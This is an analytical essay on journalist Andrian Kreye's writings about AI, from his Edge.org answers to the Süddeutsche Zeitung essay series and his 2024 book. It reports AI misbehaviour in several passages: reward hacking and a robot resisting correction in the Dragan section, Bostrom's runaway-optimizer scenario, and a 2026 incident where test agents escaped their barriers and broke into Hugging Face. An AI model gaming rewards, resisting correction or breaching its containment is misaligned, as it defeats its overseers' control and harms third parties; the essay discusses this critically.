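# Andrian Kreye on Artificial Intelligence: His Süddeutsche Zeitung Essays and the Book Der Geist aus der Maschine

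## Kreye's career and the newspaper series on AI

Andrian Kreye (born 1962) is a German journalist at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national daily newspaper in Munich. He has written about digital culture since 1989 and at length about artificial intelligence (AI) since the mid-2010s. His main texts on AI are a short essay for the website Edge.org in 2015, a 2018 newspaper report that won him the Theodor Wolff Prize (a leading German journalism award), and the book *Der Geist aus der Maschine* (2024), a history of the digital world. He ran the newspaper's arts and ideas pages for thirteen years, and in 2019 he started a long series of essays there on AI by scientists and philosophers.

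### From Tempo to the feuilleton

In 1985 Kreye was one of the founding editors of *Tempo*, a "Magazine for Zeitgeist" in Hamburg. Two years later he became a correspondent in the United States for German publications and television stations, and he stayed until 2006, according to his biography on Edge. He joined the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in 2000, first as its cultural correspondent in New York, according to a speaker's biography, *Andrian Kreye*. His early books, which have little to do with computers, include a study of minority cultures in the US, a volume of short stories and a collection of reports from Bosnia, Colombia, Rwanda and Sudan.

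Kreye moved back to Germany in 2007 to take over the newspaper's feuilleton, and he has been editor-at-large and columnist since autumn 2020. DLD's *Andrian Kreye*, the speaker page of a Munich innovation conference, lists him in the same post; its latest entry is a January 2025 conversation about computing with living neurons. His first book on AI, the 120-page *Macht euch die Maschinen untertan* (roughly "Subdue the machines", an echo of Genesis), came out in 2018, though Edge dates it to 2019. Frankfurter Buchmesse's catalogue *KI Kollektion 2018 Books on tour* (2018) describes how he visited laboratories and interviewed enthusiasts and critics for the book.

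The feuilleton is the section of a German newspaper for arts, ideas and intellectual debate. It runs reviews of plays and records alongside essays by philosophers, historians and scientists. On 24 April 2019, for instance, an essay on how to program robots shared a page of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* with a column on new pop albums. Technology became a subject for the feuilleton largely through a rival paper, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and its editor Frank Schirrmacher. Around the turn of the century, according to the press digest Perlentaucher's *John Brockman*, Schirrmacher popularised the phrase "third culture" in Germany, meaning a merger of the humanities with the natural sciences. A typical example is Schirrmacher's *Das Unbehagen an der digitalen Macht* (2010), in which two writers on the internet, Clay Shirky and Evgeny Morozov, debate whether the network helps rebels or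 the governments they rebel against. The feuilleton covered Twitter for its effect on society rather than its market value, and German editors later put AI there for the same reason.

### Edge.org and Kreye's answers

The chief promoter of the third culture was John Brockman, a New York literary agent for science authors such as Richard Dawkins and Daniel Kahneman. From 1981 Brockman held discussion evenings under the name "Reality Club", and in 1996 he moved the debate to a website, Edge.org. Until 2018 he put one large question a year to scientists, writers and artists. He settled on the wording with three early members of the circle, the editors Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly and the historian George Dyson, as a report reprinted by Edge (2009) explains. Kreye answered every year from 2009 to 2016. His titles up to 2015 were:

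- 2009, "What will change everything?": *A New Approach to Energy Production*
- 2010, "How is the Internet changing the way you think?": *The Greatest of All Traits: The Internet Has Become Inherently Boring*
- 2011, on a concept to improve everybody's "cognitive toolkit": *Free Jazz*
- 2012, on a favourite deep, elegant or beautiful explanation: *Subjective Environment*
- 2013, "What should we be worried about?": *The Promise of Catharsis*
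- 2014, on a scientific idea ready for retirement: *Moore's Law*
- 2015, "What do you think about machines that think?": *A John Henry Moment*, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill and died

The 2016 question, in Edge's *What Do You Consider the Most Interesting Recent [Scientific] News?* (2016), was the last of the eight.

Three of the answers before 2015 deal with technology. In *A New Approach to Energy Production*, Kreye (2009) predicted that biologists would soon grow fuel in laboratories, so that people would manufacture energy instead of harvesting it. He pointed to the geneticist Craig Venter's work on a microorganism that turns carbon dioxide, sunlight and water into fuel, and he expected the change to end the world's dependence on oil regions, which persists seventeen years later. Kreye (2010) is less enthusiastic in *The Greatest of All Traits*. He recalled an afternoon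 in 1989 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told him that what a computer is connected to matters more than its power. He also recalled taking a phone line apart in Dakar to reach a node in Paris. By 2010 the internet simply worked, and he considered this dullness its greatest virtue. He wrote that the internet had made his thinking faster but had not changed any of his convictions.

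The 2014 answer comes closest to the later arguments about AI. Moore's Law is the projection, made by the engineer Gordon Moore in 1965 and revised in 1975, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kreye (2014), in *Moore's Law*, expected it to fail once transistors shrank below five nanometres, but he wanted to drop it sooner because people had begun to use it to describe the course of history. A doubling curve tracks a single quantity, whereas he saw digital progress as many simultaneous changes in science, politics and social life, most of them hard to quantify. The music business shrank while book publishing did not. The Arab Spring had much in common with Iran's failed "Twitter revolution", but its results varied greatly even within North Africa. In his view, the curve therefore creates an "illusion of predictability in the least predictable of all fields",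 namely history.

The Scientific American blog post *What scientific idea is ready for retirement?* read Kreye's essay as an argument against believers in the singularity, the predicted moment when AI passes human intelligence and then improves very fast. The best known of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues from exponential growth in computing. That reading fits only half the essay, because Kreye denied that a curve can forecast history but also wrote that digital progress would not even slow down when chips reached their limit. He also repeated the expectation that quantum computers would become a reality in three to five years, which proved too early.

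By then the newspaper had begun to print Edge's material on AI. *Was denken Sie über Maschinen, die denken?* (2015), published in the feuilleton, introduced nine answers to Edge's question for that year, including those of Google's Peter Norvig, the musician Brian Eno and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In the Süddeutsche Zeitung (2015), the computer scientist David Gelernter argued that a thinking machine is impossible and that computers and minds have as little in common as pumpkins and Puccini. He reasoned that a mind consists of thinking and of being, or feeling, and that being cannot be computed.

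### The series "Der Geist in der Maschine"

The larger undertaking began four years later. Brockman had gathered scientists, philosophers and artists for a project on AI called "Possible Minds", which led to a book of 25 essays. Selinger's (2019) review, *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, distinguishes two kinds of AI. Narrow AI performs one task or a few, such as reading handwriting or ranking posts, and was already shaping society. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was speculative in 2019, would handle as broad a range of problems as a human can.

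Kreye had been a guest at one of the evenings of Brockman's project in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the physicist Max Tegmark compared AI to a missile that needs precise human control. On 15 March 2019 Kreye opened the newspaper's series, whose title translates as "The Ghost in the Machine". In *The Overdue Debate*, Kreye (2019) called for the humanities and the natural sciences to think together about machines that learn and make decisions on their own. He began with the golem and the film *2001*, which imagine machines with consciousness and free will, and wrote that the technology's possibilities exceed even scientists' imagination, whether or not machines ever acquire either. The newspaper would print essays from the project and invite replies from Europe. A note at the head of the instalments described AI as an epochal leap that raises questions no discipline can answer alone.

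In his own contribution, which appeared with Kreye's, Brockman names Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who had issued dire warnings. Such warnings concern existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bostrom explains the risk by saying that humanity's future would depend on a superintelligence as the future of gorillas now depends on humans. Brockman himself went back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of automatic control), who by Dyson's account feared instead that people would come to treat other people like machines.

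The table lists the contributions from Edge's record of the series, plus Spiekermann's reply. The dates for Spiekermann, Dragan and Galison are those of the printed page.

| Date in 2019 | Author | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | John Brockman, literary agent | A history of thinking about AI since cybernetics |
| 20 March | Steven Pinker, cognitive scientist | Most visions of AI's future miss reality; nobody need fear almighty machines |
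| 23/24 March | Sarah Spiekermann, ethicist | Developers think too little of people |
| 26 March | Alison Gopnik, psychologist | Four-year-olds learn far better than AI |
| 1 April | Daniel Dennett, philosopher | AI rearranges the world, and people must act to keep control |
| 10 April | W. Daniel Hillis, computer scientist | States and corporations already act like superintelligences, not always in people's interest |
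| 24 April | Anca Dragan, roboticist | Capable robots need an understanding of people |
| 15 May | Judea Pearl, computer scientist | Scientists no longer understand the learning systems they build |
| 4 June | Neil Gershenfeld, physicist | Artificial and natural intelligence will probably fuse |
| 16 July | Venki Ramakrishnan, biologist | The loss of human control began long ago |
| 24 July | Alex Pentland, computer scientist | Data processing must become more humane |
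| 7 August | Peter Galison, historian of science | Algorithms cannot replace judgement |
| 23 September | George Dyson, historian of science | Machines may take control through analog computing, not digital |

Galison's essay is numbered 14, so the newspaper must have printed at least two more pieces by then. The series had no common position. Pinker told readers in the first week not to be afraid, and Ramakrishnan told them in July that control was already slipping.

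Nearly all the contributors, however, came from one agent's circle, and most of the essays were adapted from a newly published book. While the series was running, in August and September 2019, Morozov, who was also a client of Brockman's, criticised Edge for accepting money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein when rumours of Epstein's abuse of under-age girls were already circulating. According to Perlentaucher, Morozov wrote in the *Guardian* that the third culture had been a perfect shield for business interests. This bears on the choice of contributors, though it is no argument against any single essay. It also makes the European replies more important than their number suggests.

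Some of the essays dealt with systems already in use. In *Ein Traum von Objektivität*, Galison discussed the algorithms American courts use to predict whether an offender will reoffend. Two psychologists at the University of Minnesota had reviewed 136 studies of prediction and found that statistical methods matched or beat expert judgement in 128 of them. Galison doesn't dispute the count, but replies that mechanical objectivity is one scientific virtue among several, and that in the 1940s trained doctors read brain-wave recordings better than the early automatic methods did. That example is old and gives weak support for trusting judges today. His point about secrecy is stronger, because it holds however accurate the program is. If one person gets ten years in prison and another gets five for the same crime because of a company's algorithm, and the defence may not inspect it, nobody can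 contest the difference.

### What machines assume about people

Dragan, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, gave German readers an introduction to alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Dragan begins with the standard definition of a robot, in which the programmer specifies the states the world can be in, the actions open to the robot, and a reward function that scores what happens. A delivery robot gets a high score for reaching its destination and loses a little for every movement. It chooses the actions with the highest total score, so it takes the quickest route. This works as long as the task can be kept separate from people, as when a program sorts cancerous cells from benign ones or a robot vacuums an empty living room.

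It fails among people in two ways, the first of which Dragan calls the coordination problem. The simplest robots assume that a person will keep moving the same way, like a ball rolling across a floor. But a driver who changes lanes straightens out again, and someone walking down a hall may turn into the bedroom. If a robot car guards against the worst thing a person could do, every movement looks too risky and the car stands still. Predicting what people intend and then reacting works better, but it still makes robots overcautious because it ignores how people respond to the robot. So the robot must estimate something of a person's inner state, allow for its own influence on that state, and make its own intentions legible, for example by moving differently when it carries something heavy.

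The other failure, which Dragan discusses as a problem of value alignment, is in the reward function itself, because people write it badly. A program rewarded for its score in a racing game found a loophole that let it collect points endlessly without winning the race. In a textbook example by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dust it sucks up blows the dust out again so that it can suck it up once more. Such a robot may even resist correction, since correction would reduce its reward. Dragan proposes that robots treat the programmed reward only as evidence of what people want, and keep asking them. The wishes of a car's passengers, its manufacturer and the pedestrians around it also conflict, and engineering cannot remove that conflict. Research can supply ways of combining their wishes, but people have to choose which one to use.

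A program that is good at maximising a badly written rule can produce any of these failures without consciousness or free will, the ideas with which Kreye opened the series. The remedy is less certain than the diagnosis, because a robot that treats behaviour as evidence needs a sound theory of how people behave, and Dragan concedes that human action is hard to compute.

Spiekermann heads an institute for information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. In her reply, which the Süddeutsche Zeitung had printed a month earlier under the title "Der Mensch: ein Fehler" ("The human: an error"), she asks what theory of people the developers already hold. She finds the answer in the industry's language. German programmers speak of the "DAU", the dumbest user one can assume. Chris Urmson, the former head of development for Google's cars, described the human driver as the last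 "bug" in the system. Even the European Commission's expert group stated on the first page of its ethics recommendations that people are known to be biased in their decisions.

For Spiekermann this matters because the image determines who gets control, such as whether the robot policeman at the door has an off switch, and whether Amazon's voice assistant Alexa orders groceries by itself or a person has the last word. She argues that insurance contracts could lead people to pay even for machines that boss them about. A severely overweight customer might get a cheaper premium for letting Alexa deliver only vegetables, and a driver might get one for leaving the wheel to the assistant. People would sell their freedom bit by bit. She sees such products as reflecting a fashion in behavioural economics for portraying people as predictably irrational and trying to "nudge" them towards better choices.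 In response she cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who finds human intelligence well adapted to its surroundings, and she would allow nudging only where the user asks for it.

Her essay also explained narrow AI through a professor in Zurich, who used his lecture slides to score AI's victories over humanity at chess, Go and cancer diagnosis as 1:0, 2:0 and 3:0. She objected that these are closed settings, which are rare in everyday life. That objection is less convincing now that chatbots handle all kinds of open-ended requests. Her evidence that developers have a low opinion of people is also anecdotal, consisting of jargon, slides and a film. The question of control does not depend on either point, and it raises a problem for Dragan's programme, because a machine that can infer what people want before they say it is also what an insurer would need to steer them.

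## The 2015 Edge answer and the 2018 report: why Kreye rejects fear of superintelligence

Kreye had made up his mind about superintelligence before he opened the newspaper's series. In his 2015 Edge answer and a long article of November 2018, he says that machines will not turn on people, and that fearing they will distracts from what much simpler systems already do. For the 2018 article he visited laboratories and offices from Rome to Austin.

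### The John Henry essay

In a folk tale from the late 19th century, John Henry drills blast holes into a mountainside in West Virginia. He races a steam hammer and wins, but dies. In *A John Henry Moment*, Kreye (2015) expects office workers to face a similar race, but he first attacks two beliefs that he calls the dogmas of a new mythology. One is the hope for a singularity in which a "synthetic spirit" surpasses the human mind. The other is the fear that machines will rule mankind and finally destroy it.

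Kreye answers the fear of superintelligence by explaining where it comes from. He writes that in films and novels about rule by machines, people are really debating their own nature, and they project human cruelty and the urge for power onto the machine. That may well be true of the films, but people can fear a real danger for bad reasons, so his explanation doesn't settle whether the danger exists.

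Kreye bases his argument against the hope for superintelligence on evolution. Human intelligence evolved through billions of years of trial and error, a "luxury" AI does not have, so he concludes that AI mimics human nature and always will. He puts the likelihood of a synthetic spirit at "nil" and calls belief in the singularity a belief in a "technological rapture", popular in insular places such as Silicon Valley.

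This argument assumes that engineers need as long as natural selection did. They built aircraft in far less time than birds took to evolve, and a program that learns from people can start with what people have already worked out. At most, the argument applies to a machine that would have to develop a mind from nothing. In the same paragraph, Kreye writes that AI might be the fastest advance of complexity in science and technology, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it lacks time.

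Kreye uses the word "nil" a second time, for the danger that machines "will develop an evil consciousness and turn against mankind". Just before this, he concedes that machines can already do the work of surveillance, warfare and torture better than people, since they do not tire and have no emotions or conflicting values. He sees the danger in the institutions that will use them. That is reasonable, since a police state does not need a superintelligence. But his "nil" covers only machines that are both conscious and evil. He does not consider a machine that is neither but still does great harm, although his 2018 article gives an example.

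### Who falls behind in the office

The forecast about work is the most concrete part of the essay. Kreye writes that digital tools will beat people at highly specialised tasks, so there will still be demand for high skills and outstanding talent, and "no computer will ever replace a scientist, an artist, an innovator". He expects the "mid-level white collar or knowledge worker" to fall behind. In his account, nobody will go down fighting in an office park, and today's John Henry will fade into a sad statistic. In 2015 Kreye thought this had not yet happened.

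Eleven years later there is such a statistic for the United States. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment now stands at 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million or roughly 4.5 per cent below the approximately 33.4 million it would have reached if it had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. Since April 2023 it has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that companies never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. This comes close to Kreye's image, because the loss shows up only against a trend line.

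It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic's hiring boom. *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (Axios, 2026) reports that finance, insurance, information and professional services had been cutting jobs on net for three years by February 2026, and that the cuts began long before AI threatened wider losses. The latest figures show job openings rising. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports 214,000 more openings in October than in September, with increases of 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. Layoffs remain near historic lows. More openings do not necessarily mean more hires, however, and the hiring rate stayed at 3.4 per cent.

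The evidence on which workers lose is firmer. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US. After they controlled for shocks to whole firms, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent in relative terms, while that of experienced workers had stayed stable. The changes occurred mainly where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and leaving out technology firms did not alter the result. The study behind the 1.5 million missing jobs is consistent with this. In the year to June 2026, the share of entry-level postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly moved in the economy as a whole. The study's subtitle in the Burning Glass Institute's list of publications,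 *All Research*, refers to AI narrowing "the first rung of office careers".

Kreye expected mid-level workers to fall behind, but so far beginners have. One could defend him by taking "mid-level" to mean ordinary skill rather than a career stage, since he contrasts it with outstanding talent. But most experienced office workers presumably have ordinary skills too, and as a group they have kept their jobs. He correctly predicted which sector would be affected, but so far not which workers. The middle may still shrink later if young workers can't gain the experience they need to advance, a risk that the researchers warn about, according to Irwin and Brown.

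### "Berührungspunkte": from Vancouver to the Vatican

In October 2018 Kreye published his short book *Macht euch die Maschinen untertan*. According to the catalogue of the Frankfurter Buchmesse, he talked to Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier for the book and tried out robots himself. He gave a talk with the same title at a TEDx event in a Munich theatre on 18 November 2018.

Six days later the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* printed "Berührungspunkte" ("Points of contact"). The full text is in the prize brochure of the German newspaper publishers' association, BDZV's *Theodor-Wolff-Preis 2019* (2019). On 26 June 2019 the article won the Theodor Wolff Prize, worth 6,000 euros, in the topic-of-the-year category, "A world in upheaval – democracy in danger?" The jury especially liked its deliberately calm and therefore untypical approach to AI, according to the press release, BDZV's *Theodor-Wolff-Preise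 2019 für Daniel Schulz, Gregor Peter Schmitz, Maris Hubschmid, Marius Buhl* (2019). Edge, which reprinted Kreye's introduction to the "Possible Minds" essays, announced that the series had won the prize, but the series did not begin until the March after the article appeared.

The article opens with a joke about intelligence quotients. Einstein's is estimated at 180 and Goethe's at 210, and Kurzweil promises the digital human 2,000. Kreye had heard Kurzweil speak in Vancouver to about fifty invited guests, most of them from Silicon Valley circles. Kurzweil told them that in the 2030s people would merge with the intelligent technology they create. The neocortex, the part of the brain that handles language and perception, made mammals capable of considered action. A digital neocortex would connect the brain to AI in the cloud, and it could grow without limit because it would not have to fit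 through the birth canal. Nobody in the room objected. Kreye attributes the applause partly to money. The accountants at PricewaterhouseCoopers expected AI to raise the world's gross product by 14 per cent, or more than 15 trillion dollars, by 2030.

Kreye places Elon Musk, who considers AI worse than nuclear weapons, at the other extreme with Stephen Hawking, though he notes that the press had misquoted Hawking. As in 2015, he finds religion on both sides. The end of mankind and the singularity remind him of the apocalypse and the rapture in the Book of Revelation. He proposes to avoid both extremes by looking at what AI can do now.

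This takes him to Rome and a project called "In codice ratio". The Vatican's secret archive fills 83 kilometres of shelves with documents going back to the eighth century. Computers could not read the handwritten ones, so about 700 years of papal records, up to the spread of printing, could not be searched digitally. Paolo Merialdo's team at Roma Tre University, three computer scientists and an expert in old scripts, began with a few pages from the 11th century, when the script was already very uniform. Their software divides each word into windows that hold halves and thirds of letters, then uses neural networks and statistical models of language to join these pieces into letters and words. Recognising the single word *sententie* ("maxims") takes more than 15,000 steps. Some 600 Italian secondary school pupils supplied the training examples by typing the modern equivalents of medieval letters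 shown on a website. They had identified five million characters, which Kreye says is not much for an AI.

Kreye describes the program as a stubborn beast that can recognise writing and language without understanding them, and classes it as narrow AI. He asks whether anyone who has watched these researchers teach a machine to read, stroke by stroke, can look forward calmly to AGI, and he clearly leans towards yes. But the project in Rome was slow because its method required people to label every character by hand. Today's language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. The pupils who did the labelling also weaken the argument from evolution. They can read a letter at a glance thanks to evolution and years of school, and the software benefited from both through their list of labels.

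A visit to Austin, Texas, raises a further problem for his sharp distinction between narrow and general systems. The designer Mark Rolston was working there on Cortex 5, a platform that lets customers build an AI from ready-made "skills". One of his colleagues combined a camera classifier, a clothing-recognition program and a mood gauge, and within minutes had a simple AI that could pick out clothes for an online shop's customers. Rolston wanted a teenager in a basement to be able to do the same. If developers can combine narrow skills so easily, a system may become broad without a single breakthrough to AGI. Kreye writes only that nobody can yet estimate what the platform means for the future.

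### Energy and the karaoke machine

Kreye counts energy among the tiresome laws of nature that slow AI down. The human cortex has 25 billion neurons, which can form about 100 trillion connections. IBM had tried to simulate such computing power eight years earlier and got as far as a cat's brain, but had no software that could use it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would cost less than 20 dollars a year in the US, while the electricity bill for a supercomputer with similar performance would be a billion dollars.

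Kreye's smaller figure is about right, since 20 watts add up to 175 kilowatt-hours over a year. But the billion dollars is a price, and prices fall. If it halved every two years, the factor of fifty million between his two bills would disappear in about fifty years, so the limit would still hold for decades. The larger flaw in the argument is that a machine doesn't have to imitate a brain to match what people can do with theirs.

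Kreye's last argument is philosophical. He argues that machines may imitate thought and even simulate consciousness, as a self-driving car does when it registers its surroundings and works out how to act in them, but that they will never have the real thing because they lack experience and emotions. He says Kenichiro Mogi and Thomas Nagel can explain this very convincingly, but he does not give their reasoning. He concludes that AI will never be more than the "karaoke machine of human intelligence".

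Kreye may be right about consciousness, but he concludes that computers will never reach human *intelligence* only by treating the two as the same thing. A chess program can win whether or not it feels anything. His karaoke image also implies that a machine can only play back what people have already recorded, which is no longer tenable. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof together with Claude, the company's AI, which had no published proof to copy. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking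 programs.

This surprised even people who follow the field closely. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. That is a reason to be cautious with the word "never", which Kreye uses freely. His sentence about scientists holds up somewhat better than the one about the karaoke machine, because a mathematician worked with Claude on the proof and Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had written a 900-page draft proof that other mathematicians are still working through. Williams also leaves open whether the ability extends far beyond mathematics and programming.

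### Facebook and the machine with one goal

Kreye dismisses the conscious superintelligence and thinks people should worry instead about AI with a narrow task and extreme power to carry it out. His example is social media. The algorithms of Facebook and Twitter had the clear and well-meant tasks of connecting as many people as possible and keeping them on the platform as long as possible to see advertisements, so that the companies could earn money. Fear, hatred and malice hold people at a screen longest, so the algorithms promoted those emotions. Kreye blames the algorithms for the decay of political debate, the rise of populists in Europe and the US, Jair Bolsonaro's presidency in Brazil, and lynch mobs in Myanmar, India and Mexico.

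Kreye cites no studies for any of this, and an election has many causes, but the mechanism is plausible. He writes that the algorithms did such damage *because* AI has no consciousness, recognises no context and dully amplifies what is already present in a society. This contradicts his reassurance a page earlier, where he gave the lack of consciousness as a reason not to be afraid.

Alignment researchers worry about this same structure. A company wants satisfied users, but satisfaction is hard to measure, so it rewards the system for time on the platform. The system then finds an unintended way to raise that number, much as Dragan's vacuum cleaner blew out dust to suck it up again. The harm depends on how capable the system is and how much it can affect. Nick Bostrom took the idea to its limit in *Superintelligence* (2014), a year before Kreye's Edge answer. In a scenario that Williams recalls,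 someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into material for computing, without malice or any need for consciousness. Claude has since proved the hypothesis without doing this, so the scenario did not forecast how the proof would come about. Bostrom was describing a machine with vastly more power over its surroundings.

Kreye could reply that Facebook never lost control of its algorithms. The company chose the goal, profited from it and could have changed it, which supports his 2015 view that institutions are the danger. This reply is strong for social media but weaker for systems that act against the wishes of the company running them. John Cohn, a chief scientist at IBM in Munich whom Kreye presents as a cautious optimist, discusses that possibility in the article, describing a hypothetical AI that has gone wild and pursues its task by any means.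 Cohn is confident that a "watchdog" in the infrastructure would catch it, since developers were all starting to build on the same basic structures and could put safety mechanisms into them.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test got past the barriers around them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the incident before a US Senate subcommittee in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

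One such incident does not make a catastrophe likely, and Kreye has some expert support on the present level of risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim is correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal report, so their check was fairly light. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much wider access to data, also judged the risks of AI that automates research to be low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own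 early-warning threshold. Kreye meant his "nil" to hold permanently, whereas a risk that is low because the models are still too weak will rise as they improve.

Kreye ends the article hopeful. He considers the "techlash", the public anger at digital companies, justified, and he thinks that underestimating the next phase of AI would be as irresponsible as ignoring climate change. But he believes that the digital society is learning from its mistakes. In 2017 leading researchers and entrepreneurs met at Asilomar in California and drew up ethical guidelines, which he calls a kind of philosophical source code for the technology. Deutsche Telekom also published guidelines. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, which had about seventy members when he wrote. These commitments were all voluntary, and Kreye does not discuss what should happen to a company that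 breaks them. He also does not mention that Facebook, his main example of the harm AI had already done, was one of the Partnership's five founders.

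## The book Der Geist aus der Maschine (2024)

Kreye ended his 2018 article with the belief that the digital society learns from its mistakes, and this belief became the premise of *Der Geist aus der Maschine* ("The ghost out of the machine"), published by Heyne in Munich in 2024. The book's title changes one word of the newspaper series' title, "The Ghost *in* the Machine", because Kreye now sees AI leaving the machines and entering people's lives. In about 350 pages, he tells the history of the digital world as he witnessed it, from a visit to MIT in 1989 to the chatbots of the 2020s. He says he writes from a reporter's experience, without a historian's analysis.

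Booksellers note that Kreye's book was in the running for the Deutscher Wirtschaftsbuchpreis 2024. Aufbau Verlage's *Sabine Adler auf der Shortlist für den Deutschen Wirtschaftsbuchpreis* (2024) describes this as a 10,000-euro prize for the best business book of the past twelve months, awarded by the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, the Frankfurt Book Fair, Goldman Sachs and RoboMarkets. Press reviews are scarce. The publisher's free sample includes the preface and first chapter, where Kreye makes his argument, and a table of contents that summarizes each of the 24 chapters in a sentence.

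### From the Media Lab to the chatbots

The table groups the chapters from the contents page in Kreye.

| Chapters | Titles in English | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Hunters and gatherers; Digital antiquity | MIT's Media Lab and the counterculture of San Francisco |
| 3–6 | Rise to world empire; The Middle Ages; The Renaissance; The Enlightenment | Internet law in the Clinton years, the World Wide Web, a new kind of intellectual |
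| 7–9 | The industrial revolution; The robber barons; Colonialism | Amazon, private space flight, Germany's early role in AI |
| 10–14 | Hate and agitation; Automation; Revolt of the masses; Nazis; Sabotage | Online hatred, the early debate about AI, the Arab uprisings, WikiLeaks |
| 15–20 | The labour movement; Panopticon; Nation-building; The Facebook papers; Call to genocide; A superpower's shift to the right | The techlash, surveillance, Facebook, Elon Musk |
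| 21–24 | AI worldwide; The iPhone moment; Superintelligence; Supernova | AI's move from research into everyday life |

Only about a quarter of the book is mainly about AI. Kreye first encountered the subject in the spring of 1989 at the Media Lab, which the computer scientist Nicholas Negroponte had founded four years earlier. Kreye was 26 and did not much want to visit "computer people". Negroponte expected the telephone, books, newspapers, film and television to merge into a single medium centred on the computer. His researchers were working on a newspaper that sorted the news by each reader's interests, screens that responded to fingertips, and computers to be worn on the body. Most of this came true. Kreye quotes the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who as late as 1995 mocked Negroponte in *Newsweek* for predicting that people would soon buy books over the internet.

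Kreye's eyewitness account is not always exact. He remembers the lab's "Back Seat Driver" as a project to steer cars without human help, but the program spoke directions to a human driver.

Kreye's main historical claim is that the digital society began with the fall of the Berlin Wall. During the Cold War the military paid for basic research and could wait for results. When Danny Hillis, who later wrote for the newspaper's series, linked 64,000 processors in one computer, at first only DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, contacted him. After the Soviet Union collapsed, money came increasingly from companies and investors, who wanted results soon. Many scientists, Kreye writes, then hoped less for a eureka moment than for an idea that would take them to the stock market. This explains well why the motives changed, but the starting date is too neat, since Negroponte was already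 winning over media companies before the Wall fell.

The chapter titles come from Kreye's belief that the digital world has gone through the same phases as human history. Ten years earlier, in his Edge answer on Moore's Law, he had called history the least predictable of all fields. A loose parallel with the past is a weaker claim than a curve like Moore's Law, but Kreye also uses it to make a forecast. He thinks that experiences with new technologies resemble or even repeat each other, so those of the last three and a half decades are enough to take away people's fear of AI.

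### Justified fears and "future shock"

The preface begins with the fear of AI. Kreye writes that nearly half of Germans and more than half of Americans are afraid of it, and that the American share was a third three years before. The American figures resemble those of the Pew Research Center, but Pew asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI, which is milder than fear.

Kreye thinks people are right to fear losing their jobs and losing control, and to worry about growing injustice, false news, digital attacks and autonomous weapons, because digital technology has been making these problems worse for years. He calls the end of humanity "the least worry" that AI gives people, although some AI pioneers talk about the technology as if it were a monster, a meteorite or a weapon of mass destruction.

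Even if surveys find that few people worry much about extinction, they can't establish how likely it is. Kreye's list also doesn't separate everyday dangers from existential ones as cleanly as he suggests. It includes loss of control, which would be an existential risk if it were permanent.

He also calls the fears symptoms of a "future shock", a phrase Alvin Toffler made famous in 1970 for the distress of people who go through too much change in too short a time. Kreye sees change at a similar speed today, with institutions dissolving, machines taking over mental work, and even emotions becoming data that a computer can process. He does not contradict himself, since a fear can be both justified and a symptom of stress. But the diagnosis shifts attention from the danger to the state of the person who is afraid, much as his 2015 essay did when it traced the fear of machines to human cruelty.

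Kreye tries to calm his readers by pointing out that AI did not appear suddenly. It dates from the 1950s, and he writes that even the new models, which act on their own and produce text, pictures and video, have existed for over ten years. That is too generous, because the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, dates from 2017, and hardly anyone outside the field had talked to such a system before the end of 2022. He concludes that humanity is not entering the new phase unprepared, but most people's only preparation was using search engines and social media.

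### Nobody knows, and nobody need be afraid

Two sentences near the end of the preface seem to contradict each other. Kreye writes that it is certain nobody need be afraid of digitalisation or AI. A page later, he writes that nobody knows whether AI will harm humanity or help it solve problems such as climate change and disease.

Kreye distinguishes fear from caution, and says the history of the digital society can take away the first and sharpen the second. He doesn't define either word, but the sensible reading is that fear paralyses people while caution makes them act. On this reading the two sentences are consistent, because "nobody need be afraid" is advice about a state of mind rather than a claim about how dangerous AI is. It therefore doesn't support the "nil" of 2015.

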